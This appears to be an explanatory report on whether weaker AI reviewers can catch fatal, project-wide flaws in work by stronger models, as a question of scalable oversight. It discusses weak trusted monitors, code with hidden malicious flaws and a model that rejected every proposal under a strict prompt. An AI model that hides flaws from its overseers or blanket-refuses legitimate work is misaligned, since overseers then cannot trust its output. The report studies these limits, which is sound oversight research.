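# Model capability and the detection of fatal flaws: what weaker reviewers miss and what that means for oversight

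## What is a fatal flaw, and how is the ability to find one measured?

A fatal flaw is a defect that stops a piece of work from achieving its aim or supporting its main claim, even if everything else in the work is sound. The work may be a research plan, a proof, a scientific paper or a computer program. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write all of these, and researchers increasingly use them to check the work too. The *author* is the model or person that produced the work, and the *reviewer* is the model or person that checks it. Research papers also call the reviewer a critic, verifier or judge. A model's review of its own output is usually called *self-critique*.

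The reviewer is often a cheaper and weaker model than the author. The most obvious reason is cost, because checking happens in bulk. In *Variation in Verification*, a 2025 study of how models check answers to reasoning problems, each author model wrote 64 attempts at a problem and a reviewer filtered them, so a single problem could require 64 reviews. Zhou, Xu and colleagues, who ran the study, warn against defaulting to expensive models where simpler ones might do. One compromise is a cascade. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judge goes first, and its verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise a stronger judge decides without seeing the first verdict. In one set-up of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), such cascades could match the best single judge on most test sets for less than half its cost, though they added little accuracy.

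Another reason is that a developer may trust an older, weaker model more than a new one whose aims nobody has established. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its research frontiers ways for people and relatively trusted weaker systems to monitor smarter untrusted ones. The developer of the most capable model also has no stronger model to check it with.

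*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer, whether a person or a model, reliably supervise a stronger AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes two earlier uses of the term. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for making limited human oversight sufficient to train a model. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

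### A wrong sum and a wrong comparison

Suppose a local council wants to know whether a tutoring programme raises pupils' mathematics results. It offers the programme to 60 primary schools, lets each decide whether to join, and expects 30 to accept. At the end of the year it will compare the average test score in the schools that joined with the average in those that declined. It budgets £4,000 for each of the 30 schools and lists the total as £102,000.

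The budget total should be £120,000, but two of its digits are swapped. This is a *local error*, a mistake that a reader can see and correct within one passage or step, in this case the budget line.

The plan's other defect is not visible in any single line. Schools that volunteer probably differ from schools that decline. A school might volunteer because it has an energetic head teacher, or because a run of bad results frightened its governors. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of social programmes, points out that people who take up a programme may be more motivated than the rest, or may have lower grades, so the bias can run in either direction. If the schools that join score three points higher, the council cannot tell how much of the difference the tutoring caused. Recruiting 600 schools would make the estimate of that difference more precise but would not remove the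 bias.

Apart from the sum, no sentence in the plan is false. Schools may choose, and the council can compute the comparison. The problem appears only when a reader considers the recruitment rule, the comparison and the aim together. This makes it a *project-wide flaw*, a defect that a reader can see only by considering several parts of the work together, or its parts together with its aim. It is also fatal, because the council would finish the study without an answer to its question.

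A real evaluation shows how much depends on the rest of the plan. In *Action Tutoring Year 6 Mathematics Programme Quasi-Experimental Impact Evaluation*, Staunton and Welbourne (2026) studied a volunteer-led programme in English primary schools, which also weren't assigned at random. They gave up on matching individual pupils because they believe teachers tend to pick pupils in danger of falling behind, making tutoring look less effective than it is. Instead they compared 61 participating schools with 305 others, weighted to resemble them on measures such as past results and the share of pupils on free school meals. They concede that some school-level selection bias may remain, but expect it to be very small. They cite Weidmann and Miratrix (2020), who drew 42 estimates of selection bias from 14 comparisons in English primary schools in *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* and found that the underlying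 bias centred around zero. This finding is reassuring about such studies on average, but less so about any single one.

The council's reliance on volunteers is fatal because nothing later in the plan compensates for it, which a reviewer could not know from the recruitment paragraph alone.

### Scope, severity and subtlety

"Project-wide" and "fatal" describe different properties of a defect, though the tutoring plan makes them easy to confuse. *Scope* is how much of the work a reviewer must read together to see the defect. *Severity* is how much damage the defect does. A third property, *subtlety*, is how hard the defect is to notice.

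A fatal flaw can be narrow in scope. NHLBI's *Study Quality Assessment Tools*, checklists from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, treat a clinical trial as fatally flawed if the dropout rate in one group is at least 15 percentage points higher than in the other. If a trial has two equal groups and 5% drop out of one and 25% out of the other, the overall dropout rate is 15%. That is within the guidance's usual limit of 20%, but the 20-point difference between the groups still makes the trial poor quality. A reviewer can see this from two numbers in one table. A flaw can also be wide in scope but trivial. If an abstract gives a result as 0.83 and a page near the end gives 0.84, the reviewer has to compare distant passages to find a discrepancy that hardly matters.

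Severe errors tend to span more of a paper, but some sit within a single section. Finding substantive errors often means cross-checking assumptions, claims and evidence across a whole manuscript, according to *Beyond Imitation* (2026). *FLAWS* (2025) is a collection of errors that models planted in scientific papers to invalidate their claims. Among the valid errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for it, the largest group was in the methodology section alone, and another large group spanned the methodology and the results.

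Severity and subtlety are harder to separate, and some benchmarks combine them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real papers at three "severity" levels: subtle, clear and blatant. A typo, for example, counts as subtle, and a contradiction between the abstract and the body counts as blatant. For almost every reviewer, the average catch rate rose along this scale. But damage and visibility rise together on it, so we can't tell from this result which of them the reviewers responded to. The scale also has no natural place for a grave defect that is easy to overlook.

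Such defects are not hard to make. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and had a model introduce one methodological flaw into each. The median edit changed 2% of a plan of about 1,050 words, or about twenty words. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first batch was so basic that ordinary models found the errors immediately, and making errors that were harder to find required deleting text. When something has been left out, the reviewer has no wrong sentence to notice, as with the missing safeguard in the tutoring plan.

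Other researchers have measured these properties one at a time. *PRISM* (2026) separates critical flaws from minor ones in scientific papers. An automated system called Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws and 47% of the minor ones, compared with 31% and 25% for the human baseline, so the critical flaws in that collection were easier to find. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) isolates scope by sorting claims about novels according to how much of the book a reader needs to check them.

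### Counting catches and false alarms

Imagine 100 research plans, 20 of them fatally flawed and 80 sound. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of flawed plans that it flags. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound plans that it wrongly flags. *Balanced accuracy* averages the catch rate and the share of sound plans that the reviewer accepts:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [catch rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)]

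Five invented reviewers would score as follows.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans flagged (of 20) | Sound plans flagged (of 80) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Lenient | 5 | 4 | 25% | 5% | 81% | 60% |
| Careful | 14 | 8 | 70% | 10% | 86% | 80% |
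| Severe | 18 | 40 | 90% | 50% | 58% | 70% |

A reviewer that rejects every plan has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because its verdict doesn't depend on what the plan contains. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, instead overrates a reviewer that approves every plan. If 80% of plans are sound, that reviewer scores 80%. Balanced accuracy gives both reviewers 50%, the same as random guessing.

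Balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of a reviewer's flags are right, which also depends on how common flawed plans are. The careful reviewer flags 22 plans, and 14 of those flags are right. If only 10 of the 100 plans were flawed, the same rates would yield 7 correct flags and 9 false ones, so most flags would be wrong while balanced accuracy stayed at 80%. This matters in practice because fatal flaws can be rare, and NHLBI tells its reviewers that they will generally not see one in the studies they assess.

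*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. It labelled 458 proposals as low in soundness and 641 as high, based on the conference reviewers' scores. These scores are an imperfect standard, because the reviewers had seen the full papers. Under an ordinary prompt, the models caught 26.0% of the unsound proposals on average and accepted 91.8% of the sound ones. When told to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they caught 80.1% of the unsound proposals on average but accepted only 36.2% of the sound ones. Under that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so it caught all the unsound ones without distinguishing them from the sound ones.

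Averaging each pair of figures gives a balanced accuracy of about 59% under the ordinary prompt and 58% under the strict one. On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher without making them better at telling good plans from bad. For this reason, a catch rate reported without a false-alarm rate should carry little weight. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges that its method does not measure false alarms, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on untouched copies of the papers and found false-alarm rates below 10% for most reviewers.

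The terms used for these measures can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues treat a correct answer as the "positive" case, so their "true negative rate" is the catch rate. For Ho and colleagues, a "false positive" is a flawed proposal that a model accepted, so it is a missed flaw rather than a false alarm.

### Verdicts, critiques and choices

All these rates depend on what counts as a catch. The simplest output is a *verdict*, accept or reject, which is easy to score. But a reviewer can reach the right verdict by luck. One that rejected the tutoring plan because of the £102,000 would get full marks despite missing the fatal flaw.

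A *critique* states what is wrong and why. For the tutoring plan, it would have to mention that volunteering schools may differ from the others and that the comparison doesn't account for this. Critiques are more useful to an author but take more work to grade, since someone has to judge whether the stated problem is the planted one. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies to make this judgment, and the panel's first vote was unanimous in 93.5% of cases. The grading rule also affects the score. *ProReviewer* (2026) counts an error as found only if it appears among the weaknesses in the final review, and some of the failures were errors that the system had identified in its working log but left out of the review.

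The reviewer may instead have to *choose between two versions*, one sound and one flawed. Ebadian and colleagues showed models an original experiment plan beside a tampered version, once in each order, and gave credit only when the model picked the original both times. Guessing would score 25%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. This format helps a good deal, because the reviewer can compare the texts and focus on where they differ. When models instead scored each plan separately, and a pair counted as correct if the original got the higher score, every model did worse than in single side-by-side comparisons, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 got 68.8% of pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. Real plans come without a sound version for comparison, so the results from separate scoring are the better guide to practice.

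A model can name the planted flaw and still prefer the flawed plan when the two plans are shown in the opposite order. In the cases where a model picked the original plan in only one of the two orders, the researchers had another model read its stated reasons. Among the more capable models, over 86% of those reasons named the flaw.

### What "stronger" can mean

Researchers use several criteria to call one model stronger than another. The crudest is size, measured by the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Zhou and colleagues compared open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Another criterion is recency. On the side-by-side test of Ebadian and colleagues, Opus 4.6 got 43% of pairs right in both orders, far below the newer Opus 5.

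Task scores measure capability more directly. Zhou and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 64 times and used its share of correct answers as its capability score, whether it served as author or reviewer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess. The *capability gap* is the difference in general ability between author and reviewer, whichever measure is used.

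A model can also do better by using more *test-time compute*, the computation that goes into one answer, such as by reasoning for longer or making repeated attempts. Ebadian and colleagues found that extra reasoning raised every model's accuracy, with diminishing returns. But it was a poor substitute for a better model. Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best.

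A model's general capability does not reliably predict how well it reviews papers. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three frontier models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on astrophysics papers with planted errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions alone raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%.

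Specialised training further complicates the ranking. In *ProReviewer*, a specially trained reviewer with 8 billion parameters caught 27% of planted errors, while a system built on a general model with 397 billion caught 21%. That is a difference of about seven errors across 115 papers, too small to support a firm conclusion. Zubeldia and colleagues tested a different 8-billion-parameter reviewer, which other researchers had trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. It caught fewer than 3% of the errors in their test, even in machine-learning papers, the field it was trained on.

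## Why might a project-wide flaw take more capability to find than a local error?

Catching the fatal flaw in the tutoring plan requires several things that correcting the budget does not. The work has roughly five steps: represent the whole plan, search it for conflicts and omissions, judge how each defect affects the plan's aim, rank the defects, and report the decisive one. People and models probably don't follow these steps in strict order, but a reviewer that fails at any of them will either miss the flaw or not report it as decisive.

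### The steps of a review

To represent the plan, a reviewer has to keep in mind at once what the council wants to learn, how schools enter the programme and which averages the council will compare. A reviewer that remembers the recruitment rule only as "about 30 of the 60 schools will take part" has lost the detail that reveals the flaw, because that description fits a lottery equally well.

Nothing in the text prompts the next search. The recruitment rule and the comparison conflict only in light of the aim, and a reader will notice the conflict only by asking why some schools would accept the offer and others decline. The search also has to cover what the council left out. The council could have held a lottery among the interested schools or, as Staunton and Welbourne did, weighted the other schools to resemble the participants, but the plan includes neither.

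To judge how much the defect matters, the reviewer can imagine the study finished and ask what the council has learned about tutoring. It has learned very little. With the budget error, the council is £18,000 short and asks for more money. Comparing the two outcomes makes the flaws easy to rank. A reviewer can still fail to report a flaw it has found, as when the *ProReviewer* system noted errors in its working log but left them out of the review.

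Correcting the budget takes almost none of this. The reviewer only has to read one line, multiply 30 by £4,000 and write down the right total. It doesn't need to read the rest of the plan, make a judgement about the aim or rank the problems, because a wrong sum needs correcting whatever else is wrong. A reviewer could check every line correctly in this way and still approve a study that can't answer its question.

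### Why the extra steps could favour a stronger reviewer

Weaker reviewers are at a disadvantage partly because finding a project-wide flaw takes more steps, and they are more likely to fail at each one. If a reviewer completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it catches a flaw that needs all five steps with probability *p*⁵ and an error that needs only two (reading a line and testing it) with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.9, it catches 59% of the project-wide flaws and 81% of the local errors. At *p* = 0.7, it catches 17% and 49%. The more reliable reviewer therefore catches 1.7 times as many local errors but 3.5 times as many project-wide flaws. Real steps aren't independent, since a reviewer that understands the plan well will probably do better at the later steps, so the true gap should be smaller than the one calculated here.

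A reviewer looking for a project-wide flaw also has more places to look. A plan of 50 sentences gives a line-by-line reviewer 50 things to check, but it contains 1,225 pairs of sentences and 19,600 sets of three. The volunteer problem involves at least three: the recruitment rule, the comparison and the aim. There are too many combinations to check one by one, so an experienced evaluator goes straight to how the groups were formed, because studies of this kind often fail there. Much of a stronger reviewer's advantage may therefore be a better sense of where to look. Rereading the plan helps a weaker reviewer that missed the connection by chance, but not one that doesn't know that volunteers tend to differ from other people.

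### The case that checking is easier than producing

A weak reviewer might still find a project-wide flaw, because checking five steps, though more work than checking two, may be far less work than designing the study. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works.

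The clearest examples come with a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that settles the question. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying primes in turn means rejecting 22 of them before reaching 83, but confirming the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the same example with two 1,000-digit primes, where checking an answer still takes a split second but finding one is practically impossible.

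Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) extends the argument beyond mathematics. Leike was defending OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend. People would then concentrate on evaluating that research, which he expected to be much easier than producing it. He points out that spectators can follow matches they could never play in, and that comparing smartphones is easier than building a better one. He adds that employers don't have time to spend as long judging a job as it takes to do.

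His most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees considered the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The actual committees could also have agreed because they missed the same flaws, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how many fatal flaws either one caught. Leike says that evaluation is easier than generation in alignment research too, though he admits that his evidence strongly suggests this rather than proves it. He makes the same claim about academic research, including alignment research, in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

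### Finding a flaw, confirming it and ruling one out

Whether checking is easy depends on what the reviewer has to establish. Write F(*P*, *d*) for "defect *d* stops plan *P* from achieving its aim". Then:

- *P* is fatally flawed if there is some *d* for which F(*P*, *d*) is true.
- *P* has no fatal flaw if F(*P*, *d*) is false for every possible *d*.

Naming a defect can be enough to prove that a plan is flawed, just as naming the factors 83 and 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime. A council officer who hears "the schools that volunteer may be the ones with energetic heads" can see the problem within a minute. Without that sentence, the officer has to think of the problem, and there is no list of possible defects to work through. Approving the plan is harder still, because no single observation shows that every possible defect is absent. A reviewer's failure to find one is reassuring only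 to the extent that the search was good.

Several examples used to argue that checking is easy are less convincing when the flaw is hidden. A layperson can see that photos load on a website but not that the site stores passwords unsafely. Wei himself lists tasks where checking is the slower part. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Leike worries about code that might be malicious, which a reviewer can't safely run as a test. He concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

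Running the tutoring study wouldn't expose its flaw either. The council would get two averages and the difference between them, just as it would from a sound study.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has taken this reply furthest. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes what he sees as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who in Wentworth's reading thinks that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth says that if he researched his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find it worse than it could be, in ways that would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice when he bought them because, in his words, "I don't know what to pay attention to". Manufacturers therefore have little reason to fix such defects. In an earlier post, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he expects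 the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck when people delegate intellectual work, because an expert can deliver work that looks right but has problems the client can't see.

Leike and Wentworth draw opposite conclusions from the example of shopping, and both can be right. A shopper can compare two phones by looking at how they differ, but the comparison won't reveal a defect that every phone shares. Comparison also helped the models that Ebadian and colleagues tested, which did better when shown a tampered plan beside the original than when they scored each plan separately. Wentworth gives no count of how often his in-depth research into products reveals defects, and he grants that testing his view would be very costly. One commenter on his post reports that learning more about popular products mostly revealed merits he hadn't noticed, rather than defects.

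Another commenter on that post defends reviewers better, arguing that a good reviewer who can't follow something asks for an explanation or a simpler version, so work that is merely hard to check does little damage. The dangerous cases are those in which the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something, and the commenter expects these to be rare with a good reviewer. But the tutoring plan is such a case, because every sentence in it is easy to follow and a reviewer would have no reason to ask for clarification.

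Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that noticing and fixing the flaws in his list takes the same ability as writing the list unprompted, and that reading it and agreeing doesn't demonstrate this ability. If that were true of plans in general, a reviewer weaker than the author would have little chance of finding what the author missed. His evidence is weak. He points out that nobody else had written such a list, but other people may have had the ability and lacked the time, or may have been poor at explaining themselves, a possibility he raises and mostly dismisses. Researchers can also measure how closely checking ability follows solving ability, as Zhou and colleagues did on reasoning problems.

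The MIRI list also gives a reason why even confirming a flaw can be hard. Someone from the thirteenth century who was shown a correct air conditioner design wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. Yudkowsky thinks people will have the same problem with plans from an AI that knows much more than they do. Confirming the tutoring flaw, by contrast, requires only the idea that volunteers may be unusual. So a named flaw is easy to confirm only if the reviewer already has the relevant knowledge or can learn it from the explanation.

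One remedy is to have another model search for defects, so that a weaker reviewer or a person only has to confirm the ones it names. Approving the project is still difficult, because after the council has fixed three named defects, it doesn't know whether there is a fourth.

An author can sometimes make work easier to approve by choosing a method that rules out a whole class of defects. If the council assigned schools to the programme by lottery, a reviewer wouldn't need to think of every way in which volunteers might differ, since chance alone would decide which schools took part. The reviewer would only have to confirm that the lottery was fair and that the council compared the groups it had drawn. The study could still have other defects, such as many more schools dropping out of one group than the other. Wei makes the related point that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial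 to mark, and a good set of tests makes a program quick to check, but somebody has to prepare them beforehand.

Not every field offers such aids. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Work meant to raise a number is the easiest to evaluate. In what he calls normal science, evaluators can use experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they have to rely mainly on thinking, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. Some alignment research is conceptual, which is why he is less confident than Leike about delegating all of it.

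### Fatal but local, project-wide but obvious

Scope alone doesn't determine how hard a flaw is to find. Suppose a proof relies on the lemma that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. The lemma holds for the first 40 values, but at *n* = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the lemma is false and the proof fails. The flaw is in one line, and a reviewer could confirm it by checking one value, but a reviewer who tested only the first dozen values would miss it.

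A reviewer can also skip some of the later steps when checking a proof. A proof with an invalid step doesn't establish its conclusion, even if the author could repair it, so the reviewer can reject it without weighing that error against the others. But a research plan can still be worth carrying out despite a wrong sum or even a badly chosen test, so the reviewer has to work out which defects are fatal.

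Local checks can also be difficult when the parts come together only once. In a reply to comments on his post, Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If each has a 99% chance of doing so, the product has a 37% chance of working. No one can tell from a failure which worker was responsible, and finding out could be a large project in itself.

At the other extreme, a project-wide flaw can be easy to find. Suppose an abstract says that tutoring raised scores by three points, but the results show that they fell by three. A reviewer has to compare two distant passages to see the contradiction, but abstracts and results are in predictable places, and attentive readers routinely compare them. Zubeldia and colleagues counted contradictions of this sort among their blatant errors. The narrower claim worth testing is therefore that a flaw becomes harder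 to find when its parts are far apart *and* nothing in the text suggests comparing them.

### What each view predicts

The dispute has produced three views, which predict different catch rates. Checking may be easy in general, searching for the flaw may be the hard part, or the reviewer may lack the knowledge to recognise the flaw even when looking straight at it.

| Change | If checking is generally easy | If the search is the hard part | If knowledge is the hard part |
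|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw spans more of the work | Little change | Catch rate falls, most of all for weak reviewers | Catch rate falls only if the wider flaw needs knowledge that the reviewer lacks |
| A stronger reviewer replaces a weak one | Small gain | Larger gain on project-wide flaws than on local errors | Large gain on specialist flaws, including local ones |
| The reviewer gets a hint about where to look | Little change | Weak reviewers improve sharply and approach strong ones | Weak reviewers improve little |

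A fair test of the effect of scope would use documents of similar length and flaws of similar severity, because a weak reviewer may miss a flaw just because the document is long. Comparing strong and weak reviewers also requires catch rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%. If both find 98% of the local errors, the lack of a gap may only mean that the errors were too easy.

Hints are especially informative because they can remove one step at a time. A researcher could tell the reviewer of the tutoring plan that the plan contains one serious flaw, then that the flaw concerns recruitment, then that the recruitment rule undermines the comparison. A reviewer that finds the flaw only after the second hint probably had trouble knowing where to look, while one that still fails after the third probably doesn't understand selection bias. Any such test also needs to give the same hints on sound plans,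 because a reviewer told that the recruitment has a serious flaw may well report one that isn't there.

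## Do models miss whole-document flaws more often than local ones?

Experiments on scientific papers haven't settled this. Models miss many flaws that a reader can see only by comparing distant parts of a paper, but they also miss wrong numbers in a single line. In these experiments, the wider flaws are often also subtler, or come with longer documents or less specific requests to the reviewer, so it is hard to tell how much the flaw's scope matters. The results so far suggest that how noticeable a flaw is matters at least as much as how much of the paper it spans. Models often catch an obvious contradiction between an abstract and the rest of the paper, but often overlook a mismatch that nothing in the text draws attention to.

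### Fatal errors in machine-learning papers

*FLAWS* measures how often models find an error that destroys one of a paper's main claims. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list the main claims of 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. For each claim, the model then rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held but the text still read smoothly. The final dataset has 713 altered papers, 448 with errors by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5, and some of the original papers appear in both groups. Human readers checked 59 papers and accepted 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT-5's as real scientific errors.

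The collection excludes most of the errors the two models wrote. Each model first threw out those it considered too easy. It then searched the altered papers, knowing that someone had broken a claim, and found about half of the remaining errors. The researchers discarded those too, so every error in the collection was missed at least once by the model that wrote it.

The reviewing models read each altered paper as a PDF and returned up to ten excerpts that might contain an error, with the most serious first. An excerpt counts as a catch if it is close enough to a passage that the planted error affects. For an affected passage *x* and an excerpt *y*:

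similarity(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (word edits needed to turn *x* into *y*) ÷ (number of words in the longer text)

The automatic scoring counts a reviewer's quotation as a catch if its similarity to the affected passage is above 0.5. If the passage has 20 words and the quotation gets four of them wrong, the similarity is 0.8. A match with part of a longer passage also counts, so quoting one sentence out of five is enough, and a judge model can credit excerpts that the formula misses. In the 253 cases where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 91% of the catches that the automatic scoring had counted.

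| Reviewer | Error among the first three excerpts | Error among the first ten excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even with ten attempts, GPT-5 missed six in ten of these errors. In about half of its catches, it listed the relevant excerpt fourth or later, although the planted error had invalidated a main claim and the prompt asked for the most serious problems first. Some of the excerpts it ranked higher may have contained real problems, since papers that pass peer review also contain errors.

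The scoring is generous in one way, because reviewers don't have to explain what is wrong. If the tutoring plan were in the collection, a reviewer that quoted the recruitment rule because it thought 30 schools too few would get credit for finding the selection bias. The choice of errors makes the test harder, but not equally hard for every reviewer. Gemini had already missed 63% of the errors once, which may partly explain why it found the fewest with ten attempts. Because every altered paper contains an error, the scores can't measure how often these reviewers would report an error in a sound one.

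These scores are catch rates for well-hidden fatal flaws. Their main limitation for the question of scope is that they combine errors confined to one section with errors that run through several.

### What a long document costs the reviewer

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes scientists really make, so Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected real ones in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors from 83 recent papers in ten fields, from mathematics to medicine. They kept an error only if the scientists who wrote the paper had admitted it. The admission led to a retraction in 32 cases and a correction in the other 59.

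The reviewers received the full text and figures, which averaged about 13,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and 18 images, and had to list every error with its location. OpenAI's o3 caught the most errors, 21.1%, but only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an admitted error. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 10.1% of the errors and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.9%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the scores themselves, which are a poor guide to how current models perform.

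In one of these comparisons, the researchers gave five models only the page that contained the error, instead of the whole paper.

| Reviewer | Change in catch rate with only the relevant page |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.5 points |
| o3 | +8.5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning mode) | +2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 points |

Son and colleagues conclude that long documents often mask how well models can detect errors, and that Qwen has a more basic weakness. But the test used only 36 cases, so each is worth 2.8 percentage points. Gemini's gain amounts to about five more errors detected, and o3's to about three.

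The two models with the best scores on full papers gained the most from being given the right page, and the others gained little or nothing. The right page is also a strong hint about where to look, so weak reviewers should have gained the most if searching was their main difficulty. The result fits the view that weak reviewers often can't recognise an error even when it is on the page they are given.

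The test covered only local errors. The researchers left out errors that span several sections, which no single page could reveal, as well as equations and proofs, because mathematical papers rely on notation and results from elsewhere in the text. The gains therefore measure how much the rest of a paper hinders a reviewer looking for a local error. Whether project-wide flaws are even harder to find remains an open question.

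Figures had a similar effect on most models. For 48 errors that a reader can find from the text alone, removing the images raised GPT-4.1's catch rate from 0.5% to 8.4%. But it lowered o3's from 34.6% to 25.7%, and also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The images seem to have distracted most of the weaker models but helped the two strongest follow the paper.

Two of the papers that specialists examined by hand show how a reviewer can fail when it has to connect distant parts of a text. Two mathematicians had withdrawn one of them because a gap in the core arguments for two theorems invalidated most of the work. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap didn't affect, and their objections were wrong.

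In a materials-science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the syntheses. The lower range is the concentration in the final mixture, while 0.2 M is the concentration of the acid before it is added. The paper mentions the final concentration only once and never shows the calculation that connects the two. A reviewer that compares distant passages can therefore report a false contradiction because it misunderstands how they are related.

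### Asking for a review and asking for errors

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, aimed directly at flaws in how the parts of a paper fit together. They treat a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the paper's findings:

- A finding *f* is sound if every conclusion in the set C(*f*) is sound and together they support *f*.
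- A conclusion *c* is sound if every result in the set R(*c*) is sound and together they support *c*.
- A result is sound if the method follows good practice and could plausibly produce it.

Suppose the council's tutoring study found that schools in the programme scored three points higher. It would follow that pupils in those schools did better, but not that tutoring raised their scores, because the schools had volunteered for the programme.

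Dycke and Gurevych had a model break one such link in papers from leading AI conferences. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause, which is the council's mistake. Others dropped a condition from a finding, added a result that no experiment had produced, or weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. One paper's claim to outperform text-only baselines and earlier speech models became a claim to outperform every existing model. This produced 391 faulty versions of 133 papers. Another 540 versions had harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

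Twelve automatic reviewers then wrote reports on the originals and the altered versions. They ranged from general models with a simple prompt to systems trained on past reviews. The researchers compared the reports by counting comments about the paper's reasoning, measuring the share of positive statements and recording the overall score. For none of the twelve did the faulty edits change any of these measures significantly more than the harmless edits did. The researchers summarise each reviewer's sensitivity with a ratio, averaged over the three measures:

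*z* = |average change after faulty edits − average change after harmless edits| ÷ standard deviation of the change after harmless edits

The most sensitive reviewer scored 0.126, which means that breaking the paper's logic shifted the reviewer's reports by only about an eighth of their ordinary variation after harmless edits.

This is weaker evidence of blindness than the title suggests, because none of the three measures records whether the report mentions the planted flaw. Suppose a reviewer makes five comments about the original paper's reasoning. When it reviews the faulty version, it replaces a comment about sample size with one about the false claim. The count is still five, even though the reviewer noticed the flaw.

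The reports also varied a great deal between an original and a harmlessly edited copy. Depending on the reviewer, 27% to 57% of distinct assertions appeared in both reports. That much variation could hide a modest response to the planted flaws.

To check that their method could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych constructed an artificial one, which scored 1.702. It paraphrased an existing report, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the report's score. Because paraphrasing kept the rest of the report's content the same, this reviewer had little of the variation that might hide a real reviewer's response to the flaw.

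Some of the edits may not have deserved a worse review either. One changed ChatGPT's consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, which is an error but not obviously a fatal one. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, although their agreement on this was weak.

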